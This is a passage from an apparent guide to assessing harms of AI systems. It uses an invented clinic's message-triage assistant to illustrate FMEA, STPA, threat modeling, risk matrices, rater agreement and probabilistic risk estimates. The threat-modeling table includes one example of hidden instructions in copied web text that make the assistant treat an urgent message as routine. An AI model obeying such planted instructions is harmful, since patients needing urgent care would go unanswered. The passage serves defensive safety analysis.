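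A team can also fill in the table without any failure rates. "Marks an urgent message as routine" is worth writing down even if nobody can work out from the model's design how often it will happen. The clinic can measure how often it happened in one month, but that rate holds only while patients keep writing in the same way. Khlaaf's objection also hardly applies to the ordinary equipment, such as phones and screens, that makes up much of the assistant. The clinic can reasonably use FMEA for those parts, treat any probabilities for the model with suspicion, and use another method to study how the parts and people work together.

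### Following who controls what

STPA is the obvious method for tracing how a harm would come about. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when a system loses control of something, whether or not a part has failed. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) teaches it in four steps.

The team first names the harms it wants to prevent, which STPA manuals call losses, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the clinic, the harm is that a patient dies or is injured because they didn't get urgent care. The hazard is that nobody who can act on an urgent message has read it.

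A hazard can last a long time, which often leaves time for somebody to step in and prevent the harm. If the clinic closes at six on Friday and opens at eight on Monday, a message can wait for 62 hours. Thomas and colleagues therefore write two kinds of requirement for a hazard, one to prevent it and one to make sure somebody finds out if it happens anyway. The clinic might require that a nurse read every urgent message within five minutes, and that a doctor on call get an alert if she hasn't.

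In the second step, the team draws the system as a set of control loops. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that can act on something else. It chooses its actions according to its picture of the situation, which depends on the feedback it gets. The team puts whoever has the most authority at the top. In words, the clinic's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | What it can do | What feedback it gets |
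|---|---|---|
| Clinic manager | Sets staff hours, decides which checks staff make, and turns the assistant on or off | Complaints, and a monthly count of messages answered |
| Nurse | Telephones patients, sends ambulances and closes urgent messages | The urgent queue, and what patients tell her |
| Receptionist | Passes urgent messages that the assistant missed to the nurse | The routine queue, on the next working day |
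| Assistant | Marks messages as urgent or routine, replies to patients and offers appointments | The text of each message |

The team can already see that when a receptionist finds an urgent message in the routine queue, she passes it to the nurse, but nobody tells the manager. The manager sees only that the assistant answered 20,000 messages and few patients complained, and may conclude it is working well.

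The order of the rows is also open to debate. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use an AI warning system, the system constrains the doctors' decisions. At the clinic, the nurse can correct the assistant's label only on messages she sees, and the assistant determines which ones those are. For a patient whose message goes into the routine queue, the assistant has more control than the nurse.

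### Finding unsafe actions

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would lead to the hazard. It might be unsafe to leave the action out, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Thomas and colleagues have people write each answer as a sentence that names the controller, the action and the circumstances.

| What is wrong with the action | Unsafe control action at the clinic |
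|---|---|
| Missing | The nurse does not telephone a patient when he has written about chest pain |
| Wrongly given | The assistant offers an appointment on Tuesday when the patient needs an ambulance |
| Mistimed | A receptionist passes on an urgent message on Monday when the patient sent it on Friday evening |
| Stopped too soon | The nurse stops trying to reach a patient when he has not answered her first call |
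| Stopped too soon | The manager ends the receptionists' check of routine messages when the assistant still misses six emergencies a month |
| Continued too long | The manager keeps the assistant running when the urgent queue has stopped updating |

The words after "when" matter most, because hardly any action is unsafe in all circumstances. In a workshop for engineers, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (*STPA for Software Systems*, 2025) asked whether a butter knife is safe to use, which depends on whether you are buttering toast or poking the knife into an electrical socket.

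Only one of the clinic's six unsafe actions is the assistant's. The manager's decision to end the receptionists' check is especially easy to miss in a review of the software, because it might come a year after release and look like a sensible way to save money.

In the last step, the team works out why someone would take an unsafe action. Thomas and colleagues look for causes in four places, and the clinic can look in the same places to work out why the nurse does not call the man with chest pain.

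The nurse may have the right information and still not act. In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, two teams of engineers share responsibility for alerts, and each expects the other to respond. Two nurses who share an urgent queue could easily do the same.

Her information may be wrong or missing. The assistant may have put the message in the routine queue, or the message may be the ninth on her screen after eight false alarms. A misjudgment by the model is one of several causes that belong here.

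She may call the number on his record and not reach him because he changed numbers last year. If she does reach him, the call may still have no effect, because he doesn't understand her English, or because he decides that the pain has eased and goes to bed.

Each cause can be traced to more specific ones. Thomas and colleagues describe engineers who overlook a fault because their monitoring sends artificial requests through parts of the system that still work. The clinic would make the same mistake if it tested the urgent queue every hour with a message reading "severe chest pain". The test would pass every time, while messages about indigestion still went to the wrong place.

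### What Google found

Google began using STPA in 2020, and its engineers have publicly described one analysis in unusual detail. It covered a program that adds road closures to Google Maps. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 podcast episode, Klein recalls that everyone had already approved the design when he asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time. They found about three gaps, then asked to do more. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and analysed only about a fifth of the control diagram. They found seven design flaws and fixed them by rewriting the design document.

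One of the flaws was that the program compared each new list of closed roads with the previous list, when it should have compared it with the map itself. It added only the roads that were not on the previous list. Suppose a street closes for a parade and the program's attempt to add it to the map fails. The street is also on the next list, so the program finds nothing new and never tries again, and Google Maps sends drivers into the parade.

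The case is good evidence that STPA can find serious flaws with little work in a design that has already passed review. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Nobody gave five other engineers 27 hours to study the same design in a different way, and the people reporting the result are enthusiasts (Klein calls himself a convert). A careful FMEA could have included a row for the failed attempt to update the map, although Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed. Thomas and colleagues estimate that finding these flaws later would have meant losing weeks or months.

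They report, without giving details, that STPA had several times identified critical flaws weeks before the same flaws led to a major outage. This evidence is more persuasive because the outages happened, whereas nobody can be sure what a flaw would have done if a team fixes it first. The outages also show that tracing a harm does not prevent it unless someone acts on the result in time.

Google's engineers describe a different kind of flaw in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. In 2021, this program received a figure that was far too low for a critical service, so it scheduled a cut. As a precaution, it delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it sent no warning that the cut was coming.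 The cut caused a significant outage.

Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that software developers usually think hard about what a program should do and much less about how it gets feedback on what is happening. In one real analysis, the diagram had only four boxes, and the team saw at once that one controller wasn't getting the information it needed to make decisions. The clinic therefore has reason to start with the feedback column of its table.

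### STPA and machine learning

Google's examples are mostly conventional software, but Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three machine learning systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project in which software learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each, covering development as well as use. They used this work to write PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety.

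They found that the steps needed little change, but that the harms had to include more than injury and damage, such as loss of creativity for the artists. The most common unsafe actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that doesn't release enough insulin. Others were poor decisions, such as setting a safety filter's threshold badly, or failures of communication, such as giving developers the wrong safety requirements. They also found that developers often had no feedback loop with the people who had collected their data. The clinic should check whether it has a similar gap with the company that supplies its language model, since someone needs to report the messages that the model misreads.

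The case studies show that people can apply STPA to AI, but not that they find more harms with it than with another method. The lead author carried out the analyses, and four graduate students tested an early draft of the guideline. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that a diagram of control and feedback shows collaboration and social influence poorly. A receptionist at the clinic might tell the nurse over lunch about a worrying phone call. Nobody would draw an arrow for that conversation, but it could save a patient, and such conversations will happen less often once most patients write to the assistant instead of phoning.

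Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, used STPA on an AI system that shortlists job applicants. They treated loss of fairness as something to prevent, as an aviation engineer would treat a crash, and put the results into an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Thomas and Young (2026) report in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* that the US Air Force applied STPA before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI, and that this took about one to two weeks.

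None of the systems Rismani and colleagues studied was an AI agent, but they expected the diagrams to be useful for agents too, because the diagrams show where people do and don't have control. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise supports this, because a control diagram would have shown that the testers got no feedback from the agents during the runs. The clinic's diagram has a similar gap, because the assistant can send a prescription request to the pharmacy without anyone at the clinic seeing it.

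A language model makes the last step of STPA harder. Holthaus tells Google's engineers that the method narrows their search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, where they can find the faulty decision. But no such lines contain a language model's judgment that a message is routine. The clinic's engineer can read the team's instructions to the model and check what information it received. To learn more, she has to experiment, for example by sending the same symptoms in 50 wordings and seeing which ones the model gets wrong.

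### Thinking like an attacker

So far, the analysis has covered only people who mean well. In threat modeling, the team considers who might attack the system, what they want and where they could reach it. Security specialists usually try to protect the confidentiality of information, its integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and the availability of the service. An attack on integrity or availability could leave an urgent message unanswered.

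| Who attacks | What they want | Where they reach the system | How an urgent message goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former partner | To control a patient | Her account, with a password he still knows | He adds "I'm fine now" to her message, and the nurse closes it |
| A patient in a hurry | A faster reply | The message form | He writes "chest pain" on every request, and others copy him until the urgent queue fills up |
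| A criminal gang | A ransom | The clinic's network | It shuts the system down, and no messages arrive |
| A vandal | Disruption | A health website that patients copy text from | Hidden instructions in the text make the assistant treat the message as routine |

The impatient patient will probably turn up sooner than the gang, and he doesn't need any technical skill. A security specialist might still leave him out because he is hardly a criminal.

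Threat modeling can't replace the other methods. Khlaaf explains that security work protects a system from outside harm, while safety work keeps the system from causing harm. The case of the man with the tight chest involves no attacker, so a team that did only threat modeling would miss it. She suggests treating threats as one kind of hazard within a wider safety analysis.

STPA can account for this. Thomas and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could fake or tamper with a control action, and a team can ask the same about feedback. The former partner's "I'm fine now" is false feedback to the nurse, so the team can add him to the causes it has already found for her failure to telephone. Including him also leads the team to consider whether a nurse should ever close an urgent message without speaking to the patient, which it would have missed in the FMEA table.

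### Time, training and old diagrams

STPA takes more effort to learn than someone used to FMEA's table might expect. Holthaus describes how Google tried to teach it to its staff, starting with a class of 40 people in 2021. A two-day workshop on control diagrams was too short to teach people how much detail to leave out. The seven participants had also brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to understand them well enough to help. A later three-day workshop covered the whole method, but only about half of those who registered came. Most who came enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems afterwards.

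Google has therefore moved to short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework. Its engineers also do less of the analysis than the method's inventors recommend. Klein says they rarely have time to finish an analysis, usually because they find so much in the first fifth. Stopping early is sensible for a map, but it leaves most of the possible causes unexamined, so a team that does so should record which parts of the diagram it didn't reach.

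People can also use the vocabulary without doing the analysis. Thomas and Young audited a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. They scored it against an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025. Of 70 items, the project had not addressed 57 at all and had fully addressed none. The engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced person to guide them and no plan for reviewing the work. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching and an experienced facilitator for a first project.

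The low score is partly unfair, as Thomas and Young admit, because the standard did not exist when the project began. They welcome the audit's findings because people might otherwise have concluded that STPA doesn't work. They have a stake in defending STPA, since Thomas helped develop it and Young is a consultant. They may be right that the method wasn't at fault in this case, but always blaming the team for failures while crediting STPA for successes would mean that no result could count against it.

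Even a good diagram goes out of date. Google's engineers complain in the USENIX article that ordinary software diagrams are almost always incomplete or old. Control diagrams should last longer because they contain less detail. Holthaus says they typically have 10 to 15 boxes, while an ordinary diagram that he considers simple by Google's standards has 33. But control diagrams also include people, whose work can change without anyone telling the engineers. If the clinic's manager moves the end of the nurse's shift from six o'clock to four, the code stays the same, but an urgent message sent at five on a Friday now waits until Monday. So the product manager starts recording staff hours in the description of the assistant.

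## Deciding which harms matter most

The clinic's team has listed 16 possible harms and can't work on all of them at once, so it has to choose which to tackle first and which would be bad enough to delay the release. Teams usually start by rating the severity and likelihood of each harm. But raters often disagree, and the common ways of combining their ratings can rank a fatal harm the same as a nuisance.

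### Rating severity and likelihood

A severity scale needs a description of each level, because people use words such as "serious" very differently. The scale below comes from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in a version that Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) adapted for *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

| Severity | NHS criteria | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
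| 1, very low | Minimal injury, no time off work | A patient goes a day without her hay fever tablets |
| 2, low | Minor injury or illness, one to three extra days in hospital | A patient takes a double dose and spends a night under observation |
| 3, medium | Injury that needs professional treatment, four to 15 extra days in hospital, effects on a small number of patients | A woman who could not get an appointment spends a week in hospital with an infected leg |
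| 4, high | Long-term disability, more than 15 extra days in hospital | An untreated heart attack leaves a man too weak to work |
| 5, very high | Death, several permanent injuries, effects on a large number of patients | A patient dies of internal bleeding |

The scale works well for injuries, but the team has to add its own examples of fear, lost income and loss of privacy. It also mixes how badly a harm hurts each person with how many people it hurts. A mistaken text message to every patient could reach the top level, alongside a death, because it affects many people. Recording the number of people separately is better.

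Likelihood is harder to rate because it depends on what the team counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecast with a 40 percent chance of rain. This could mean that it rains at some point on 40 percent of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40 percent of today. Similarly, a single conversation with an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm, even though at least one conversation over a year probably will.

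The clinic's assistant misses six of 200 urgent messages a month. A developer could report this as 0.03 percent of all messages, 3 percent of urgent messages, or a near certainty of missing at least one urgent message in any given month. All three are correct, but a developer who wanted a low risk rating would choose the 0.03 percent figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend estimating the probability in more than one way. The clinic could avoid much of the problem by reporting the monthly counts, six missed out of 200 urgent messages, instead of a score.

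A failure that never occurs in testing may still occur in use. Suppose the assistant made 1,500 prescription requests in testing and none was for the wrong patient. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 1,500, or one in 500. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to collect less data if it may treat "never observed" as "probability zero". *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which is about the tests that developers use to compare AI models, instead starts every possible failure at a likelihood of 1 and lowers it only if the test's creators have acted to prevent it.

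### What else should count

Two harms that are equally severe and likely can still deserve different treatment if only one can be undone. A receptionist can move an appointment that the assistant booked for the wrong time, but nobody can undo the disclosure if it reveals to a girl's parents that she takes a contraceptive pill. The team should also ask whether anyone would notice the harm in time to limit it. A pharmacist will probably query three identical requests, but a nurse may not realise for hours that the urgent queue has stopped updating.

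It also matters who bears the harm. The team already knows that its 3 percent average combines two very different rates, 10 percent for second-language writers (3 of 30) and just under 2 percent for everyone else (3 of 170). A count alone wouldn't show this difference, because each group had three missed messages. The clinic should therefore list the two groups separately and give both the count and the rate. Because the sample includes only 30 messages from second-language writers, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

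*AI Harmonics* (2025) offers a more formal way to include this. It ranks stakeholder groups by how severely an AI system can harm them, then measures how concentrated each kind of harm is with a version of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to measure income inequality.

The people who rate harms are rarely the ones who would suffer them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and thought governments and developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues see a problem of incentives, since those who could prevent a harm often don't suffer from it. The same problem exists on a smaller scale at the clinic, where the patient may die if the assistant misses a heart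 attack, while the engineer would be affected far less.

### The risk matrix

To combine severity and likelihood, many teams use a *risk matrix*, a grid with one on each side. The team gives every cell a priority before placing any harms in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. A simple one for the clinic might look like this:

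| | Less than once a year | Once a year to once a month | More than once a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grave harm** | Medium | High | High |
| **Serious harm** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Minor harm** | Low | Low | Medium |

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little rigorous research had tested whether such grids improve decisions, and showed mathematically how they can make decisions worse. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks get the same label. In the clinic's matrix, a minor harm that happens twice a month gets the same rating as one that happens 2,000 times a month. With 16 harms and three labels, at least six harms must share a label.

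A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and more severe harms are rarer, with the two numbers always adding up to 0.75. A harm with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so it gets a low rating. A harm with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is high on one, so it gets a medium rating. But if risk is severity multiplied by frequency, the harm rated low has a risk of 0.14 and the harm rated medium has a risk of 0.035. Cox warned that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

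Severe harms are often rarer, partly because people have already worked to prevent them, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on real data. They used 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, and the more severe ones were much rarer. The matrix put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in the same category, but it ranked the medium risks above the low ones. The reversal that Cox described appeared only when the researchers added made-up infections that followed the same pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

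Their figures also give reason to question Cox's standard, which treats severity multiplied by frequency as the true size of a risk. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, which they considered very mild, a severity of 10. But TT virus was so common among donors that its risk came out 30 times that of HIV (3 against 0.1). Few patients would agree with that order. The researchers chose the severity numbers themselves, and a different choice could have reversed the result. So a matrix that ranks risks differently from the multiplication is not always wrong.

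Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations, but argues that they prompt people to discuss risks and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is plausible, because if a nurse puts a harm in the top row and an engineer puts it in the bottom one, they have a disagreement to discuss. But a matrix may not be the best way to present the result to others. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that matrices were not always better than plain text.

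### The priority number

Teams that use FMEA often add a third rating for how hard a failure is to detect. They rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply them to get a *risk priority number*. The clinic's team tries this on two harms:

| Harm | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient takes her old blood thinner together with the new one | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
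| A patient has to rewrite her message in simpler English | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |

Multiplying the ratings can give a fatal bleed the same score as the annoyance of rewriting a message. The multiplication treats the bleed, with a severity of 9, as three times as bad as the rewriting, with a severity of 3, but the scale only ranks harms and doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with real quantities, given as a range when the true value is uncertain.

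The score is also very sensitive to small disagreements. If one person rates the occurrence of the blood thinner harm as 1 and another rates it as 3, their priority numbers are 36 and 108. The rewritten message scores 72, so the first person would rank the blood thinner harm below it and the second would rank it above.

The detection rating should describe whether somebody would notice the problem early enough to prevent the harm. This rating also causes confusion because a death is easy to notice once it has happened. A team that rated detection as 1 for that reason would make the priority number as low as the other ratings allow.

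AI companies use similar formulas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score from 1 to 64. The more detailed version of the formula replaces severity with how long a hazard lasts and how suddenly it begins. Duration and suddenness are useful to know, but they don't distinguish a permanent injury from the permanent loss of a photo album.

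### How far raters agree

Ratings would be easier to trust if different people gave similar ones. Three of the experiments on finding harms also measured how much their raters agreed.

| Study | Raters | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Farsight) | Seven, with three for each harm | Weighted kappa | 0.14 for likelihood, 0.09 for severity |
| Wu and colleagues (AI LEGO) | Two | Weighted kappa, before discussion | 0.64 for likelihood, 0.51 for severity |
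| Govers and colleagues (workshops) | Five for each item | Kendall's W | 0.71 overall |

*Kappa* measures how much raters agree beyond chance, from 0 for no more agreement than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The weighted version treats ratings of 1 and 4 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. The Farsight raters therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, although all seven had experience in responsible AI. For severity, kappa for individual pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.31, so some pairs agreed less than chance.

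The raters may often have given the same answer despite the low kappa figures. In the sample of harms that Wang and colleagues published, well over half of the likelihood ratings were 3 out of 4. When most ratings are the same, raters often match by chance, and kappa adjusts for that. But a ranking depends on the harms that stand out from the rest, and the raters could not agree on which ones those were.

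The AI LEGO raters agreed much more, possibly because they were two graduate students working on the same project or because they rated harms from detailed briefs. Colleagues with similar backgrounds may also agree because they overlook the same things. After comparing their ratings, the two settled their differences and wrote a shared rubric. Other teams could benefit from writing one before they start.

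*Kendall's W* measures how similarly several people order a set of items. It can't be compared directly with kappa. Two raters who put every harm in the same order get a perfect W even if one of them always scores a point higher, which would lower their kappa. Five people who ordered items at random would get a W of about 0.2 on average, not 0. The raters also judged benefits and mitigations as well as risks, on qualities such as novelty, so the figure of 0.71 covers more than severity and likelihood.

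### Keeping the disagreement

If raters agree as little as they did for Farsight, the order of a ranked list depends heavily on who did the rating, and averaging hides the disagreement. One participant in the Farsight study suggested that an incorrect AI summary of an article could damage a journalist's reputation. Three raters gave this a likelihood of 1, 4 and 3, which averages 2.7. Ratings of 3, 3 and 2 would have the same average, even though those raters more or less agree. Wang and colleagues suspect that the higher ratings came from people who knew something about how journalists use language models. If so, the less informed rating pulled the average below the better-informed ones.

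The clinic's team should therefore write down a reason for every rating. Suppose the engineer rates the severity of the incident with the girl's contraceptive pill as 2, because he sees it as an email sent to the wrong address. The nurse rates it as 4, because she once treated a girl whose father had thrown her out of the house. An average of 3 represents neither view. The engineer may change his rating once he hears the nurse's reason. If they still disagree, the team can ask somebody who works with teenagers.

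Some disagreements are about facts, such as how often patients share an email address, and the team can settle them by counting. Others come from people picturing different events, so the team needs to describe the harm more precisely. The rest are about values. An engineer can't measure whether a small chance of death matters more than daily frustration for hundreds of people, and the people affected should have a say.

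Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Over three rounds, experts rated the risks anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. They agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where the typical rating of a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable". A small team may well find the same pattern, which is a good reason to sort harms into a few broad groups rather than argue over whether one ranks seventh or eighth.

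The five risks rated most severe in the study had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. The ranking also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

### Harms too rare to count

A team may have no data on rare, severe harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that expert judgment may be necessary in such cases, but that researchers have not properly explored its limits for advanced AI.

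The estimates from Saeri and colleagues show part of why harms are hard to rank. Assuming no new precautions, their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, and a reader can't tell which one an expert had in mind. Even with practical precautions, all 24 risks kept at least a 5 percent chance. That may partly reflect how people spread percentages over a five-level scale, since few will put almost nothing on the top level. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as expert beliefs, not real-world frequencies.

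The probability of each step that leads to a catastrophe is usually easier to estimate than the probability of the catastrophe itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Engineers apply this idea in *probabilistic risk assessment*. In a nuclear power station, for example, they work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each.

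Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version of the method for AI developers. Assessors trace how a feature of the system could lead to harm, break the scenario into parts and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Because there is little historical evidence, they place probabilities in broad bands, each perhaps ten times as high as the last, instead of giving exact figures.

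The clinic's team tries this on its worst scenario, in which the assistant orders the wrong medicines for hundreds of patients. The team estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year that an update to the model passes its tests but makes the assistant mix up patients. If that happens, the mix-up has a 1 in 10 chance of starting on a long weekend, when nobody at the clinic is looking, and the pharmacy then has a 1 in 10 chance of missing it too. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance each year.

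All three numbers are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could range from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. The exercise is still useful because it shows how much the estimate depends on the pharmacist's checks, and nobody on the team has asked her what they are.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more elaborate version to study criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. It first models the harm they would do without AI, then estimates how AI changes each factor. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities, combines the estimates and shows how uncertain the total is.

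The method is harder to apply to AI than to a power station. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators and transformers. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram, and its behaviour can change with the next update. A low total therefore covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of.

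### Fixed limits

A team that ranks harms only by likelihood times severity can make a bad decision even if its estimates are good, because an extreme harm can look minor if it is unlikely enough. A mix-up that harms 200 patients and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year works out at 0.02 patients harmed a year, which would put it near the bottom of the clinic's list. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk.

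Some argue that the AI Act implies a *severity-first* approach, in which an assessor asks how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is. The Act bans some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with certain exceptions), without requiring anyone to calculate how often they would cause harm. This approach also saves work, because a team only has to estimate probabilities for the harms that are severe enough to need them.

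A fixed limit, or *threshold*, separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers an action when a system crosses it. Some AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on the limit before knowing the result makes it harder for a team to adjust a score until the product passes. But somebody has to choose where the limit goes, and a limit that ignores benefits can be too strict. The AI Act, for instance, bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

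A limit expressed as a probability has the same weakness as the score it replaces. The clinic could forbid any risk of mass poisoning above one in a million a year, but it couldn't check whether the assistant met that standard. It is better to limit something the team can observe, such as how long a message about chest pain can go unread.

### The clinic's ranking

The invented clinic's team decides against a single score. It considers severity first, on the five-level scale, and uses counts where it has them. Where it doesn't, it writes down a range and who disagreed. Six of the entries look like this:

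| Harm | Severity | How often | Would anyone notice in time? | Who bears it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses an urgent message from a second-language writer | 5 | 3 a month, out of 30 | Not at weekends | Patients who may also struggle on the telephone | Fix before release |
| The assistant misses an urgent message from anyone else | 5 | 3 a month, out of 170 | Not at weekends | Patients | Fix before release |
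| A patient takes her old and new blood thinners together | 5 | No count; perhaps 1 to 10 times a year | Only if the pharmacist does | Patients whose hospital has changed their medicine | Fix before release |
| A girl's parents learn that she takes a contraceptive pill | Engineer 2, nurse 4 | No count; perhaps 1 to 10 times a year | No | Teenagers | Ask someone who works with teenagers |
| A woman who only telephones can't get an appointment | 3 | Not yet counted | Only if she complains | Patients who don't go online | Count unanswered calls first |
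| A patient has to rewrite her message in simpler English | 1 | About 100 times a month | Yes | Second-language writers | Improve later |

The first two rows list how often messages are missed and how severe the worst likely result is, so the team notes that it doesn't expect six deaths a month. It also adds the mass mix-up of medicines to the harms it must fix before release, despite the 1 in 10,000 chance of it happening. The product manager objects that this is the least likely harm on the list. The nurse agrees, but points out that it is the only one that could poison several hundred people in a weekend.

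## Getting the whole team to understand the risks

The people who ranked the harms of the clinic's assistant understand them, but they are only some of the staff who will build and run it. Someone has to explain the harms to the others, a few of whom will think the subject has nothing to do with their work.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, describe a technology organisation where many data scientists thought that responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on unfairness and other harms, did not apply to their models. The researchers watched about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions in 2023 and also interviewed staff. A governance team had written templates and training materials and coached the data scientists in using them. One data scientist skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and traced only the data sources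 she needed for her own task. Another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

Nahar and colleagues suspect that the news is partly to blame. Data scientists have read so much about bias by race and gender that they may assume a system that involves neither can't do harm. This conjecture comes from a single organisation, where the researchers could take notes but not record. They also point out, reasonably, that earlier tests of tools such as Farsight did not control for participants' motivation. People who volunteer for such tests probably care more about harms than their colleagues do, so the tools may help an ordinary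 team less than they helped the participants.

### Stories about the reader's own product

The researchers tried to reach these less motivated people, whom they call "non-champions", with *sticky stories*, short accounts of how the reader's own product could hurt someone. The idea comes from *Made to Stick*, a business book about what makes ideas memorable. A sticky story is concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the reader's system. The stories should also cover diverse people and harms.

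In one of them, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. David is the only employee who uses the accessible lift, so the software learns that it is rarely used and puts off its repairs. During a shareholders' meeting, the lift breaks down with David inside, and he is stuck there for hours.

GPT-4o wrote the stories from a description of each system, its purpose and an example of its use. The process had eight steps:

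1. Start from a fixed list of harms, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. List the stakeholders, including some the developers may not expect. For a film recommender, these could be producers whose income depends on whether people see their films.
3. Give each stakeholder possible characteristics, such as age or ethnicity.
4. Write a story for each combination of harm and stakeholder.
5. Write new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid.
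6. Sort the stories into ten groups by similarity and take some from the five smallest groups.
7. Make them more concrete and severe. A second model checks each story and can send it back up to three times.
8. Choose the two most severe stories that also have the other qualities.

The researchers then compared 120 sticky stories about 15 products with 120 ordinary stories, which the same model had written from a single instruction.

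| Quality | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |

The sticky stories were also somewhat more diverse, measured by how much their titles differed in meaning. GPT-4o rated the four qualities in the table for stories it had generated itself. One researcher checked 30 stories and mostly agreed with the ratings, but found that GPT-4o had rated too many ordinary stories as severe. The perfect score for concreteness is unsurprising, since the process revised stories until they were concrete enough.

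### The test with 29 practitioners

In the main test, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects. The researchers advertised it as a study of evaluating machine learning in general, to avoid attracting only champions. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, some got two sticky stories and the others got two ordinary ones of similar length.

| Average per person | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
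|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 5.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 16.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Kinds of harm found in first task | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| New kinds of harm found in second task | 1.38 | 0.31 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones. (The paper's introduction gives the difference as ten times, which doesn't match these figures.) They also found more than four times as many new kinds of harm. This figure exaggerates the benefit, because they had found fewer in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, they found an average of 2.19 kinds of harm, about 40 percent more than the 1.54 the others found.

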